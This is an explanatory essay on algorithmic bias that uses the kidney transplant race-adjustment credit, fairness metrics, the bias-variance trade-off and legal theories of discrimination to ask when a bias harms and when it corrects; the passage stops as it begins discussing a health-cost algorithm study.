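# Telling harmful algorithmic bias from bias that corrects it

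## What algorithmic bias is and why some of it is defended

Algorithmic bias is a systematic departure of an algorithm's output or effects from some standard, such as the true value of a quantity, a moral norm or a legal rule. People usually use the phrase as a complaint, and the best-known cases are face recognition systems that make more mistakes on darker skin and risk scores that rate people of colour as more likely to reoffend. Statisticians use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, and they often prefer a biased method because its errors are smaller overall. Some philosophers and engineers use this neutral sense in debates about fairness. They argue that a bias can be harmless or even useful, and that a designer may have good reason to add one bias to offset another. Critics answer that a bias added to help one group treats people differently by group, and so may repeat the wrong its designers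 wanted to correct.

### The kidney waiting list

These two positions have conflicted over kidney transplants in the United States. Doctors usually estimate kidney function, rather than measure it directly, using a formula based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, a common formula included an adjustment that raised the estimate for Black patients. One way to start earning waiting time for a transplant is to have a low enough estimate, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's start. The national transplant network prohibited it in July 2022. Since January 2023, the network has also required hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula, and to apply for credit for the time those patients lost. *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*,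 a notice from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), gives the terms.

The credit moved one patient's start date from April 2019 to an earlier date, according to ABC News' *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands of Black patients up transplant waitlist*, which identifies the patient as Evans. In WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*, Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, calls the policy an attempt at restorative justice. Stanley Goldfarb, a kidney specialist who chairs the advocacy group Do No Harm, calls it "unfair". In a letter that the law professor Ilya Somin published as *Dr. Stanley Goldfarb Responds to Me on Race and Kidney Transplants*, Goldfarb objected that White and Asian patients would lose their places and wait longer.

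There is now some evidence on that prediction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. This weakens Goldfarb's objection but doesn't refute it. Transplants overall became more frequent over the same period, which may have hidden some displacement, and where waiting time sets priority, crediting one patient can move them ahead of another.

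Both the old formula and the credit take race into account, so the fact that they use race is not enough to determine which one caused harm and which one corrected it.

### The basic terms

The terms used to discuss algorithmic bias come partly from statistics and partly from discrimination law, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a university builds a model from the records of past students, uses it to predict which applicants will finish a degree, and admits those with high scores. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a survey for philosophers, uses a similar case throughout.

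A *bias* is a systematic departure from a stated *standard*, whether or not the departure is bad. The standard can be a statistical, moral or legal norm. If the model gives rural applicants a 50% chance of finishing on average, and 60% of them do finish, it underestimates their chances by ten percentage points, which is a bias by the standard of accuracy. One wrong prediction about one applicant is a mistake but not a bias, because it isn't systematic.

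A *wrongful bias* is a bias that is objectionable once its standard, origin and effects are known. The ten-point gap would probably be wrongful if it arose because the university had lost the records of many rural graduates, and good applicants were missing out on places as a result. A *corrective bias* is one added on purpose to offset another bias or a past disadvantage, such as a ten-point bonus for rural applicants. *Correction*, or debiasing, is the wider term for any change to data, training or outputs that reduces an unwanted bias. Recovering the lost records would also be a correction, without any bonus. *Overcorrection* happens when a correction goes past the bias it was meant to remove and creates one in the other direction. A 20-point bonus, for example, would leave rural applicants overrated by ten points.

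*Measurement error* is a gap between what the data record and what the decision-maker wants to know. If a university wants to know how much students learned but has only their teachers' impressions, it will build a model of those impressions.

In discrimination law, a *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions is restricted. *Differential treatment* means deciding differently about people because of such a trait, for example by giving a bonus only to women or only to men. The US legal term for this is disparate treatment, and the EU term is direct discrimination when the treatment is less favourable. *Disparate impact*, known in EU law as indirect discrimination, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another. For example, a minimum height for applicants would exclude more women than men without mentioning sex.

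The last four terms describe groups in numbers. A *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Let groups A and B each send 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would finish the degree if admitted, so that the base rates are 60% and 30%. Three common measures of fairness then ask for different things:

- *Demographic parity* requires the same share of each group to be selected: P(admitted | A) = P(admitted | B).
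- *Equalized odds* requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. Among people who would finish, A and B have the same chance of admission, and among people who would not finish they also have the same chance.
- *Calibration* requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group: P(finishes | score s, A) = P(finishes | score s, B) for every score s.

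With these base rates, three admission rules give the following results.

| Rule | Admitted (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Share of those admitted who finish (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight: admit exactly those who would finish | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Admit 45 from each group, best prospects first | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% |
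| Imperfect model with equal error rates | 56 / 38 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 63% |

Admitting people with perfect foresight satisfies equalized odds and calibration but breaks demographic parity. Admitting equal numbers from each group restores parity, but it turns away 15 people in A who would have finished and admits 15 in B who will not. The third row is closest to real life, since no actual model is perfect. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but admitted people have an 86% chance of finishing in one group and 63% in the other, so the decision, treated as a score, is no longer calibrated.

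Fazelpour and Danks report several mathematical results showing that when base rates differ between groups, a system cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. A more sophisticated model would not avoid this conflict. A system that meets one measure will usually be biased by another, so somebody has to choose which measure matters.

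### Bias as deviation from a standard

David Danks and Alex John London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, start from a complaint about how people talk. Public discussion, they argue, puts so many different things under "algorithmic bias" that the term has little coherent content. The dispute over risk scores for reoffending, for example, mixes statistical, ethical and legal biases that enter at different points and may need different responses. Their remedy is to treat bias as deviation from a standard and to require anyone who alleges a bias to name the standard. (Rival definitions count only unfair deviations as bias.)

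They illustrate this with figures that put women at 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, so both have a statistical bias. Whether either has a moral bias depends on what the right distribution would be and how the actual one came about. They think a shortage of women is stronger evidence of discrimination than a shortage of men, because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women. But they allow that something objectionable may keep men out of speech pathology.

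The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic may have no statistical bias as a model of driving in Pittsburgh but a large one as a model of driving in the United States.

The kidney formulas are a harder case. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that had checked the formulas' estimates against direct measurements. It used "bias" in the statistical sense, meaning the median gap between the two. Formulas with a race term often overestimated the kidney function of Black patients, which supports the transplant network's position. The largest underestimate, 12.3 millilitres per minute for a standard body size, came from a formula that researchers had fitted with a race term and then run without it. That is closer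 to what Goldfarb fears, though the study included only 37 Black people. Across all the formulas that use creatinine alone, the average underestimate for Black patients was 2.1, with a margin of error that included zero.

The formula now in use was refitted in 2021 without a race term. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others. A later article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, builds on that pattern and calls the change "race-based medicine". However, an English cohort study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found that removing the race factor from older formulas did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. Better measurement could settle this factual part of the dispute, but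 the rest is about standards. If the old formula was accurate, a person who cares only about accuracy will not object to it, but a person who believes medicine should never adjust by race still will.

### Where bias enters

Danks and London list five sources of bias, but they do not claim that the list is exhaustive or that the sources are neatly separate. Two of them, the training data and what they call algorithmic focus, concern the information that goes into a model.

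*Training data* can misrepresent the population on which the system will be used, as the Pittsburgh data would misrepresent the country. Here they also give their boldest example of a bias that designers might choose, in an algorithm that helps allocate health care. Its decisions will affect the health of the future population, so a model faithful to today's figures could help preserve an unjust state of affairs. The designers might therefore train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. The algorithm is then deliberately biased by the statistical standard in order to avoid bias by the moral standard.

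*Focus* is the choice of which available information to use. A lender who ignores a morally irrelevant trait that predicts default accepts a statistical bias for a moral reason. A lender who uses a legally forbidden trait may predict default better but still break the legal standard. Danks and London call this a "forced choice" between two kinds of bias, because no option is unbiased by every standard when a sensitive trait carries real statistical information. They leave open whether it is acceptable to use gender as a proxy for a legitimate trait that is hard to measure.

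Two more sources of bias lie in how people use the finished system. *Transfer context* bias arises when people use an algorithm outside the setting its makers built it for. A self-driving car trained in America will do badly in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Less obviously, a treatment algorithm from a research hospital may rely on resources that a rural clinic lacks, and so misallocate those the clinic has. Whether a failure counts as transfer context bias or training data bias depends on what the makers intended. If they had meant the car for use worldwide, the fault would lie in its training data.

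*Interpretation* bias is a mismatch between what an output means and what its user takes it to mean. For example, regression, a standard method for fitting a relationship between variables, gives weight to anything correlated with the outcome, including the outcome's own effects. People often misread these weights as causes. A surveillance system that ranks people by "surveillance value" can also be misread. Whoever directs the cameras needs to know whether that number stands for uncertainty about who a person is, the probability that the person is doing something suspicious now, or resemblance to past offenders.

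The fifth source is *processing*, meaning bias in the learning method. Danks and London say that many, perhaps most, biases of this kind are deliberate, for a mathematical reason.

### Why a slightly wrong estimate can be the better one

Suppose a patient's true kidney function is 50, and a test reads 40 half the time and 60 the other half. The readings average 50, so the test has no bias. But every reading is off by 10, and the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is 100.

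Now let the laboratory pull each reading halfway towards 54, the average of all its patients. It reports 47 or 57. These average 52, so the method has a bias of 2. But the misses are now 3 and 7, their squares are 9 and 49, and the mean squared error is 29. The laboratory has accepted a small constant error and got rid of most of the scatter. In general,

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the reports from their own average. The raw test scores 0 + 100 and the adjusted one 4 + 25. This is the *bias-variance trade-off*. It can also make a correction counterproductive. The usual way to remove the bias from an estimate of variance is to divide by one less than the sample size. With five draws from a bell curve, that step raises the mean squared error of the estimate from 0.36 to 0.50 (in units of the true variance squared).

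In machine learning, the same idea is called *regularization*, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a model from fitting the noise in its data. Danks and London count it among the chosen biases because it favors simpler solutions, and they say it may be the right choice for predicting new cases.

More recently, Wilson (2025) argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that "trade-off" is a misnomer, because some models have low bias and low variance at once. One example is a long polynomial, a curve that can bend many times, with a penalty that grows for each higher power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model settles on the line, and otherwise it bends only as far as the data require. This does not count against Danks and London, because Wilson also holds that a model needs a built-in preference for some kinds of solution, which Wilson calls a soft inductive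 bias, to do well on new data.

The adjustment makes estimates more accurate for patients near the average and less accurate for those far from it. Suppose a patient's true function is 20 and the test reads 10 or 30. Moving those readings halfway to the average of 54 gives 32 and 42, and the mean squared error rises from 100 to 314. This matters for fairness because, if most members of a small group lie far from the overall average, a method that reduces error for the population as a whole can increase it for nearly all of them.

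### Using one bias against another

Designers can also choose a bias to cancel another one. Danks and London argue that if an organisation's data collection has a flaw that nobody can remove, designers who know the nature of the flaw can build an opposite bias into the processing. The system as a whole can then be statistically unbiased, even though neither part is. The correction can also come from a person who knows that a score is biased in one direction and declines to act on the score alone.

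Correcting a bias requires knowing its size and when it occurs, which is easy to overlook. A clinic whose scale always reads 3 kilograms heavy can subtract 3 from every reading. If it subtracts 5, the corrected readings are 2 kilograms too low. If the scale reads heavy only on some days, subtracting 3 every day makes the accurate readings 3 kilograms too low.

The paper does not clearly separate accepting more bias to reduce variance from using a statistical bias to offset a moral one. In the kidney test, bias and variance are in the same units, so anyone can add them up and see which method has less total error. A statistical bias and a moral one have no common unit, so designers who train a health-care model on the distribution they want cannot subtract one from the other. They give up some factual accuracy for the sake of a norm, and they need a reason to think that the norm is right and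 the loss of accuracy acceptable.

Danks and London accept this, and say that such choices depend on values that technology cannot supply. One of their examples is an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing near a protected historical site. The module biases the weapon away from what it would otherwise do, but few people would want it removed. Another example is a self-driving car that gives priority to its passengers. The car is biased by a standard that counts all lives equally, but not by one that allows passengers extra weight. They add that if only such a priority would persuade people to trust these cars, and the cars would greatly reduce road deaths, there might be an obligation to accept the bias, even for somebody who thinks it wrong in itself.

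### What follows from the argument

Danks and London draw the narrow conclusion that merely accusing an algorithm of bias is "uninformative". The accusation leaves out the nature, source and size of the deviation, the norm it departs from, and whether it is objectionable once everything relevant is considered. They also conclude that a perfectly neutral algorithm, even if one were possible, would not always be desirable.

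That some biases are beneficial does not justify any particular correction, such as the transplant credit or a bonus in an admissions score. Calling a bias "corrective" without saying more is as uninformative as calling it "biased", since both labels omit the same details. Fazelpour and Danks are more cautious about corrections than the 2017 paper. They write that the standard technical methods are meant to reduce ethical bias by introducing statistical bias, often require information about each person's group, and may only shift the bias somewhere else. When an institution causes the bias, they often prefer to repair the institution.

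The argument also does not answer a critic who objects to differential treatment in itself. That critic can accept that bias is deviation from a standard, name the standard (decide without regard to race), and point out that the correction deviates from it. A defender of the correction then has to reply either that another standard matters more in this case, or that the earlier bias had already violated this one and the correction only restores what people lost. Whether either reply succeeds may depend on the system.

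Telling whether a particular bias causes harm or corrects it starts with naming the standard from which the system departs. The next step is to find where the bias comes from, and above all whether the data describe people wrongly or accurately record an unequal world. If a difference between groups is real, somebody has to decide whether it carries information worth keeping. Only then does it make sense to choose a correction, identify whom it treats differently, and decide how large it should be and when it should end. The corrected system must then be tested for overcorrection, and a correction that passes may still be unlawful in the United States or Europe.

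## Naming the standard the bias departs from

The transplant credit moved many Black patients' start dates back by a year or more. Whether that made the dates biased depends on what a start date should record. If it should record the day the patient first qualified under the hospital's formula, the new dates depart from the standard. If it should record the day the patient became ill enough to qualify, many of the old dates were wrong and the credit brought them closer to the right ones. The dates alone can't settle which standard is right, so the standard has to be named before anyone can tell whether a correction removes a bias or adds one.

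### Three definitions of bias

Danks and London count any deviation from a standard as a bias. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that this definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, so every crime would be a bias, and so would an athlete's failure at a tryout where only 2% succeed. Requiring the deviation to be systematic would exclude a single burglary, but someone who burgles a house every Friday deviates systematically, and nobody would call that person biased.

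The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) gives a stricter definition in *Bias*, where an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Merely conventional norms don't count as genuine. Suppose a golf club has a custom of admitting only men, and its secretary keeps admitting women. The secretary departs from the custom systematically but shows no objectionable bias, because nobody had a good reason to follow the custom. Under this definition, anyone who calls the transplant credit objectionably biased has to show that the transplant network ought to follow the norm the credit departs from.

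The Friday burglar is still a problem, since the norm against theft is genuine. Kelly discusses two similar cases, a person who always makes the same slip in long division and one who always mispronounces the same word. Kelly answers that a definition can capture an important idea close to a word's everyday meaning without matching every use of the word. That is a fair defence for marginal cases, but it works less well for a referee who misunderstands a rule and wrongly penalises both teams for it all season. The referee is systematically wrong, but "incompetent" seems a better word than "biased".

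The referee doesn't favour either team, and Kelly's other account of bias builds on this. Typical biases break a symmetry by treating like cases differently. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time breaks the symmetry between its two sides, and people call it biased without blaming anybody. Following this account, Waters and Honenberger define bias in AI as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Under this definition, the burglar no longer counts as biased, but a police force that charges burglars from one district and lets off those from another does.

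By this definition, many biases in AI are harmless. Hospital records show more prostate cancer in men than in women, a model trained on them will reproduce the difference, and Waters and Honenberger recommend doing nothing about it. They give three reasons why a bias can be unacceptable. An *error bias* makes a system worse at representing something it should represent, as when one of four field workers on an ecological survey inflates the readings. An *unfair inequality bias* gives some people or groups less than their fair share. A *process bias* breaks a valid rule of procedure, such as a law of probability. The same bias can be unacceptable for more than one reason. If staff at a food charity always put requests from certain places last, despite a rule to rank requests by severity of need, they break the charity's procedure and treat those places unfairly.

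In a 2024 preprint with the same title, Waters and Honenberger presented error, inequality and process biases as three classes that cover the vast majority of AI biases. The published version treats them instead as grounds for objecting to a bias. This is more useful for judging a correction, because classifying a bias doesn't settle whether anything is wrong with it, whereas a ground for objecting needs an argument. Waters and Honenberger also warn that the grounds are not a one-step test, since even an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the worst-off people also gain from the system and no fairer system is feasible.

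A standard for procedures can also conflict with a standard for results. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a sample from a single city that happens to match the United States, which is a biased process with an unbiased outcome. The reviewer's example of an unbiased process with a biased outcome is a request to ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of the reviewer's philosophical work, which comes out far too flattering. An auditor who looks only at results would pass the sample and fail the description.

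The symmetry definition risks counting too much as bias. Waters and Honenberger count inaccuracy as a bias by describing it as an asymmetry between a model's answers and reality. A burglary could likewise be described as an asymmetry between what the burglar did and what the law requires, which would again make every crime a bias. The definition has to rely on the words "contextually relevant" to exclude such cases, and whoever applies it must still do the hard part, which is deciding which cases are alike.

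The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that people can agree to treat like cases alike and still disagree about which cases are alike. Many American courts use a tool called COMPAS to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Black and White defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as White defendants. Both the tool's defenders and its critics could say they were treating like cases alike, because the defenders compared people with the same score and the critics compared people who later behaved the same way. Airport security treats all passengers as alike by scanning everyone's bag, even though passengers pose different risks, and most people think that is fair.

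Waters and Honenberger count biases that repair earlier unfairness as usually good, as long as the repair does not cause worse problems than it solves. Their reason is that such a bias follows preferences people have adopted. This reason is weak, since the officials who ran segregated schools also followed preferences they had adopted. Separating the two cases requires a claim about which preference is right, which symmetry does not provide.

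### The system's own aim as the standard

Designers may not be able to avoid these choices by building a neutral system. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that neutrality is impossible for many systems, perhaps most. The paper defines a system as neutral only if no value other than its aim affects its results. For example, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if nothing except relevance affects how it ranks pages.

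Relevance is a difficult standard to apply because it has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and then covers a forgotten storm from 1984. Another explains the formation briefly and then covers Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second covers a topic that more people ask about. To rank them, the search engine must weigh informativeness against popularity. The aim of relevance does not determine the weights, so some other value, such as computational efficiency, has to. Phillips-Brown assumes without argument that no weighting is uniquely correct, which some philosophers would dispute.

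The searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but a child who has just heard of hurricanes and wants to know more has no purpose precise enough to do so. The engine could instead choose the weights at random, but a random choice is neutral only with respect to some way of dividing up the options. Suppose a news programme has time to interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. It cannot be neutral between the candidates and between the parties at once. If each candidate has an equal chance, the Democratic party has one chance in three. If each party has an equal chance, each Democrat has one chance in four and each Republican has one in eight.

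Some complaints of bias still have a point, because other values can enter in two ways, and only the first is inevitable. They can complement the system's aim by settling what it leaves open, or override it, as when a search engine ranks a plainly less relevant page above a more relevant one. When other values systematically override the aim, the system has what Phillips-Brown calls failing-on-its-own-terms bias. An admissions system that aims to rank applicants by merit would have this bias if it systematically placed women below men who clearly had less merit.

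A correction can either complement merit or override it. Suppose a university aims to admit students on merit, and two applicants, one of them rural, have different strengths with no agreed way to weigh them that puts either ahead. Preferring the rural applicant complements merit and is consistent with the university's aim. A bonus large enough to place rural applicants above clearly stronger ones overrides merit, though it would be consistent with a different aim, such as ranking people by merit and need together.

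An operator can easily escape a charge of bias by restating the aim, so the aim itself needs a defence. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a denial page from a neo-Nazi site. The page was relevant to the question, so an engine that aimed only at relevance would have been biased, in Phillips-Brown's sense, if it had systematically pushed such pages down. Pushing them down would be correct for an engine that aimed at both relevance and credibility. Phillips-Brown concludes that whether such a bias is worth avoiding depends on whether the aim is worth pursuing. The judgement also depends on whose account of the aim is used, because an operator may state one aim, intend another and be legally required to pursue a third, and the same ranking can fail one of them while meeting the others.

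In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) call the idea of "debiasing" a myth of neutrality and want developers to select training data that show ethically desirable behaviour. The impossibility of neutrality means that developers must bring in some values, but it is not evidence for any particular ones.

### What "inherently problematic" can mean

Philosophers disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever leads a person or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the flat image in the eye fits countless scenes, so human vision relies on assumptions such as that light comes from above. That assumption is usually right, but it produces illusions in some drawings. An admissions program trained mostly on successful men may reject a woman by the same kind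 of step from thin evidence to a best guess. Johnson counts both as biases and accepts that a further theory has to explain why only the program's is bad.

Johnson contrasts this with Kelly's norm-based account, on which a bias is bad by its nature. Yet according to the publisher's description of the book, Kelly also argues that morality and rationality sometimes require people to be biased. The two claims are compatible if norms can conflict. For example, most people think a good parent should spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, even though this departs from impartiality.

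So "inherently problematic" could mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for corrective bias.

It could mean *wrong whatever the effects*. Many people think that breaking a promise wrongs the other person even if no harm follows, though an emergency can justify it. If differential treatment is wrong in this way, the good effects of a transplant credit might outweigh the wrong but cannot remove it. The people who introduce the credit would then owe something to the patients who lose by it, such as an explanation and a correction no larger than necessary.

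Calling an algorithm biased could mean that it is wrong by a standard nobody may ever break, as many people think torture is. No past injustice or future benefit could then justify a correction that breaks the standard. Defenders of the correction could only argue that it doesn't break the standard.

Not every measure of fairness can have this status, because equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict when base rates differ. Even a lottery for the university places, which gives everybody the same chance, would fail to equalize predictive value, because 60% of the winners from one group will finish the degree and only 30% from the other. The university could avoid the conflict by admitting nobody. Waters and Honenberger argue more generally that nobody should have to do the impossible. People can obey a single rule such as "never decide by race", so this argument does not show that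 the rule has exceptions.

Finally, it could mean *wrong all things considered*. No bias is inherently wrong in this sense, because whether it is wrong depends on the circumstances. For example, offering prostate screening only to people who have a prostate is unequal treatment, but it isn't wrong. On this reading, a correction can't be judged wrong until someone has weighed its effects.

People arguing about corrections often confuse whether a correction is wrong in one respect with whether it is wrong overall. A critic shows that a correction treats people differently by race, which may be one thing wrong with it, and concludes that it should stop. A defender shows that it does more good than harm and concludes that nobody has a complaint. Both conclusions need further argument.

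### Anticlassification and antisubordination

*The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) compares the two standards that matter most here, which American lawyers call *anticlassification* and *antisubordination*. Under anticlassification, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by a protected characteristic, while under antisubordination it is wrong because it keeps a group down. Segregated schools were wrong by both standards, because they sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. The standards can conflict when a correction sorts people by a protected characteristic to help a group that has been kept down.

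Anticlassification starts from the individual. A White patient who falls behind a credited patient on the transplant list did not design the old formula. If that patient waits longer because of race, the fact that White patients as a group did well in the past is little comfort. In practice, the rule also spares officials from deciding which races deserve help, a decision they have a bad record of making.

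The main reply is that a decision can do the same damage without mentioning the characteristic. Literacy tests for voters in the American South did not mention race, but officials used them to keep Black people from voting. Supporters of anticlassification can answer that the tests were still racial classifications, because those officials meant to exclude by race. But then the wrong lies in the intent behind the rule rather than its wording, and that test is hard to apply to an algorithm, which has no intentions. Removing race from the algorithm's data may change little, since a postal code can reveal much of the same information. Some philosophers go further and argue that if people steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, a hiring program that favours mathematics graduates is already using applicants' sex.

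Antisubordination better explains why the literacy tests were wrong and why a rule that keeps a disadvantaged group out differs from one that lets it in. In the opinion piece *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, Thakur (2026) applies similar reasoning to current decisions, arguing that a policy of ignoring race harms communities of color because race still shapes how Americans treat one another.

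The reply is that somebody has to decide which groups are being kept down, how far, and when this has ended. People will disagree about all three, and each group has a reason to claim that it qualifies. A group's average position is also a poor guide to any one member's, so a correction can help a well-off person in a poor group at the expense of a poor person in a well-off one. Corrections also affect everyone else. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, finds a third view in the opinions of swing Justices on the US Supreme Court, whose worry about social divisiveness led them to vote sometimes to uphold race-conscious remedies and sometimes to restrict them.

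A corrective bias differs in kind from the bias it corrects only under antisubordination. The race term in the old kidney formula delayed treatment for a disadvantaged group, and the credit gives time back to the same group, so a supporter of antisubordination sees them as opposites. A supporter of anticlassification sees them as the same kind of act, with the credit at most easier to justify.

The transplant credit may be excusable under anticlassification. Many supporters of that view allow an exception for a remedy for a specific wrong, and the credit comes close to being one. It goes only to patients whom the race term delayed, and hospitals could hardly identify them without knowing which patients doctors had applied the term to. A bonus given to every member of a group because the group has suffered in general would be much harder to fit into the exception.

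Antisubordination does not justify every correction either. If a bonus leads employers to assume that everyone in a group needed one, it may lower the group's standing, and it would then be wrong by its supporters' own standard.

Both sides trace their view to Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case in which the Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages. Supporters of anticlassification read the dissent as a call for a colour-blind constitution. *The Prejudice of Caste* argues that this reading overlooks Harlan's use of the word "caste", which makes the dissent a statement against subordination.

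### Justice as the standard, and who may impose it

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, think it is a mistake to use the word "bias" neutrally. When the public demands an end to algorithmic bias, people usually mean an end to racism, sexism and other long-standing prejudices. If experts reply that every deviation from a standard is a bias, no system can be free of bias. People who resist change can then dismiss the demand as impossible, like a request for "round squares", and the companies that build the systems avoid answering for the harm.

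They would rather judge algorithms by justice, looking at power, inequality and oppression. They admit that this standard has the same weakness, because people disagree about what justice requires and a company can hide behind that disagreement too. They answer with the philosopher John Rawls's view that any reasonable theory of justice must condemn clear wrongs such as racial discrimination. Where disagreement remains, people can give each other *public reasons*, which appeal to shared ideas such as freedom, equality and fairness.

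The warning about vocabulary is plausible, and keeping a separate term for wrongful bias partly addresses it. But an appeal to justice helps least when people dispute a correction, because opponents can make the same appeal. Goldfarb called the transplant credit unfair, and fairness is on the list of public reasons.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* accepts that "bias" is a word of condemnation and that using it without blame could weaken the norm against discrimination. But it argues that if calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that somebody change it, a speaker with the power to back that demand must be able to justify it to every reasonable person. Otherwise the speaker is merely imposing their will. The paper argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias fail this test because they assume that inequality is unjust in itself, which some reasonable people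 deny.

In one medical example, trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of an eye disease caused by diabetes. An algorithm detects 97% of cases in an ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Using it, doctors would find 70 more of every 1,000 serious cases in group M and 100 more of every 1,000 outside it. Strict egalitarians would reject the algorithm because it creates an inequality. Moderate egalitarians would say the inequality is wrong in one respect but outweighed by the benefit. People who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone, or only freedom from force and fraud, would see nothing wrong. By the paper's test, a regulator should therefore not call the algorithm biased. If it found only 89% of cases in group M, those patients would get worse care than before, and people holding any of these views would condemn using it on them.

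The paper adds a condition about responsibility. Suppose members of group M make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of referrals, because discrimination at work has left many of them in insecure jobs and they cannot afford time off for screening. The more accurate algorithm finds more of their cases, but it helps others more, so their share of referrals falls to 7.1%. The injustice is real, but reasonable people can deny that a clinic has a duty to fix the labour market. On this account, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, using it is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are shirking a responsibility.

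The paper argues that even libertarians can think it wrong for a bank's program to reject a Black applicant and accept a White one with the same risk. They may oppose a law against it and still favour social pressure. This is the paper's reply to the worry that hardly any algorithm would qualify because libertarians object to so little. Edenberg and Wood would also call the bank's decision a clear wrong, so the two sides agree on the clearest cases. They disagree about a bank whose program predicts repayment accurately and lends less to a minority because discrimination in schools, housing and work has left its members poorer.

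In that case the test seems lopsided. The bank has power over its applicants, yet it has to satisfy only the most permissive reasonable theory, while a regulator who wants a correction has to satisfy all of them. Institutions remain free to correct themselves. A chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use needs no such justification, because she imposes nothing on outsiders. The requirement also applies to critics of corrections. A regulator who ordered hospitals to withdraw the transplant credit because it is "biased" would fail the same test, since reasonable people disagree about whether using race to repair a race-based harm is wrong.

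## Finding out whether the data misrecord people or record an unequal world

People who agree on a standard can still disagree about whether a system departs from it, because they disagree about what the data record. Suppose the university's files show that 60% of students in group A finished the degree, compared with 30% in group B. The files may be incomplete, because many students in B finished at a partner college that never reported their degrees. Or the files may be right, and students in B drop out more often because more of them work at night to pay rent. In either case, someone may propose raising the scores of applicants from B.

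If degrees are missing from the files, raising B's scores restores their accuracy, so even a critic who cares only about merit has a reason to support it. But if the files are right, higher scores overstate B's chances and move places from A to B. Defenders of this redistribution have to argue that the university owes it to B or that society gains from it. The difference also matters legally in Europe.

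Both explanations can be true at once. An unequal society can cause measurement error, for instance when doctors take a less complete family history from some patients than from others.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

The share of group B with a recorded degree equals the share who finished, multiplied by the share of finishers whose degree reached the files. A recorded share of 30% therefore fits many histories, including these:

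0.30 = 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.60 × 0.50

If the files are complete, 30% of B finished, but if half of B's degrees are missing, 60% did, the same as in A. More students would only make the 30% figure more precise, and a better model would only predict recorded degrees more accurately. Kusner and Loftus (2020) note in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal accounts could explain the same data set. Choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge.

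The usual check, testing a model on data held back from training, doesn't help either, because those data contain the same errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The researchers took medical images with known correct outlines and deliberately distorted the outlines for one group. When they made the outlines too large, the model's performance gap between the groups appeared to be 8.28 points on a measure of overlap, although the real gap was 1.65. When they made them too small, the gap looked smaller than it was. A designer who saw only the distorted outlines and tried to close the apparent gap could have widened the real one.

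### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known case in which researchers did have outside evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those of their patients who scored above the 55th.

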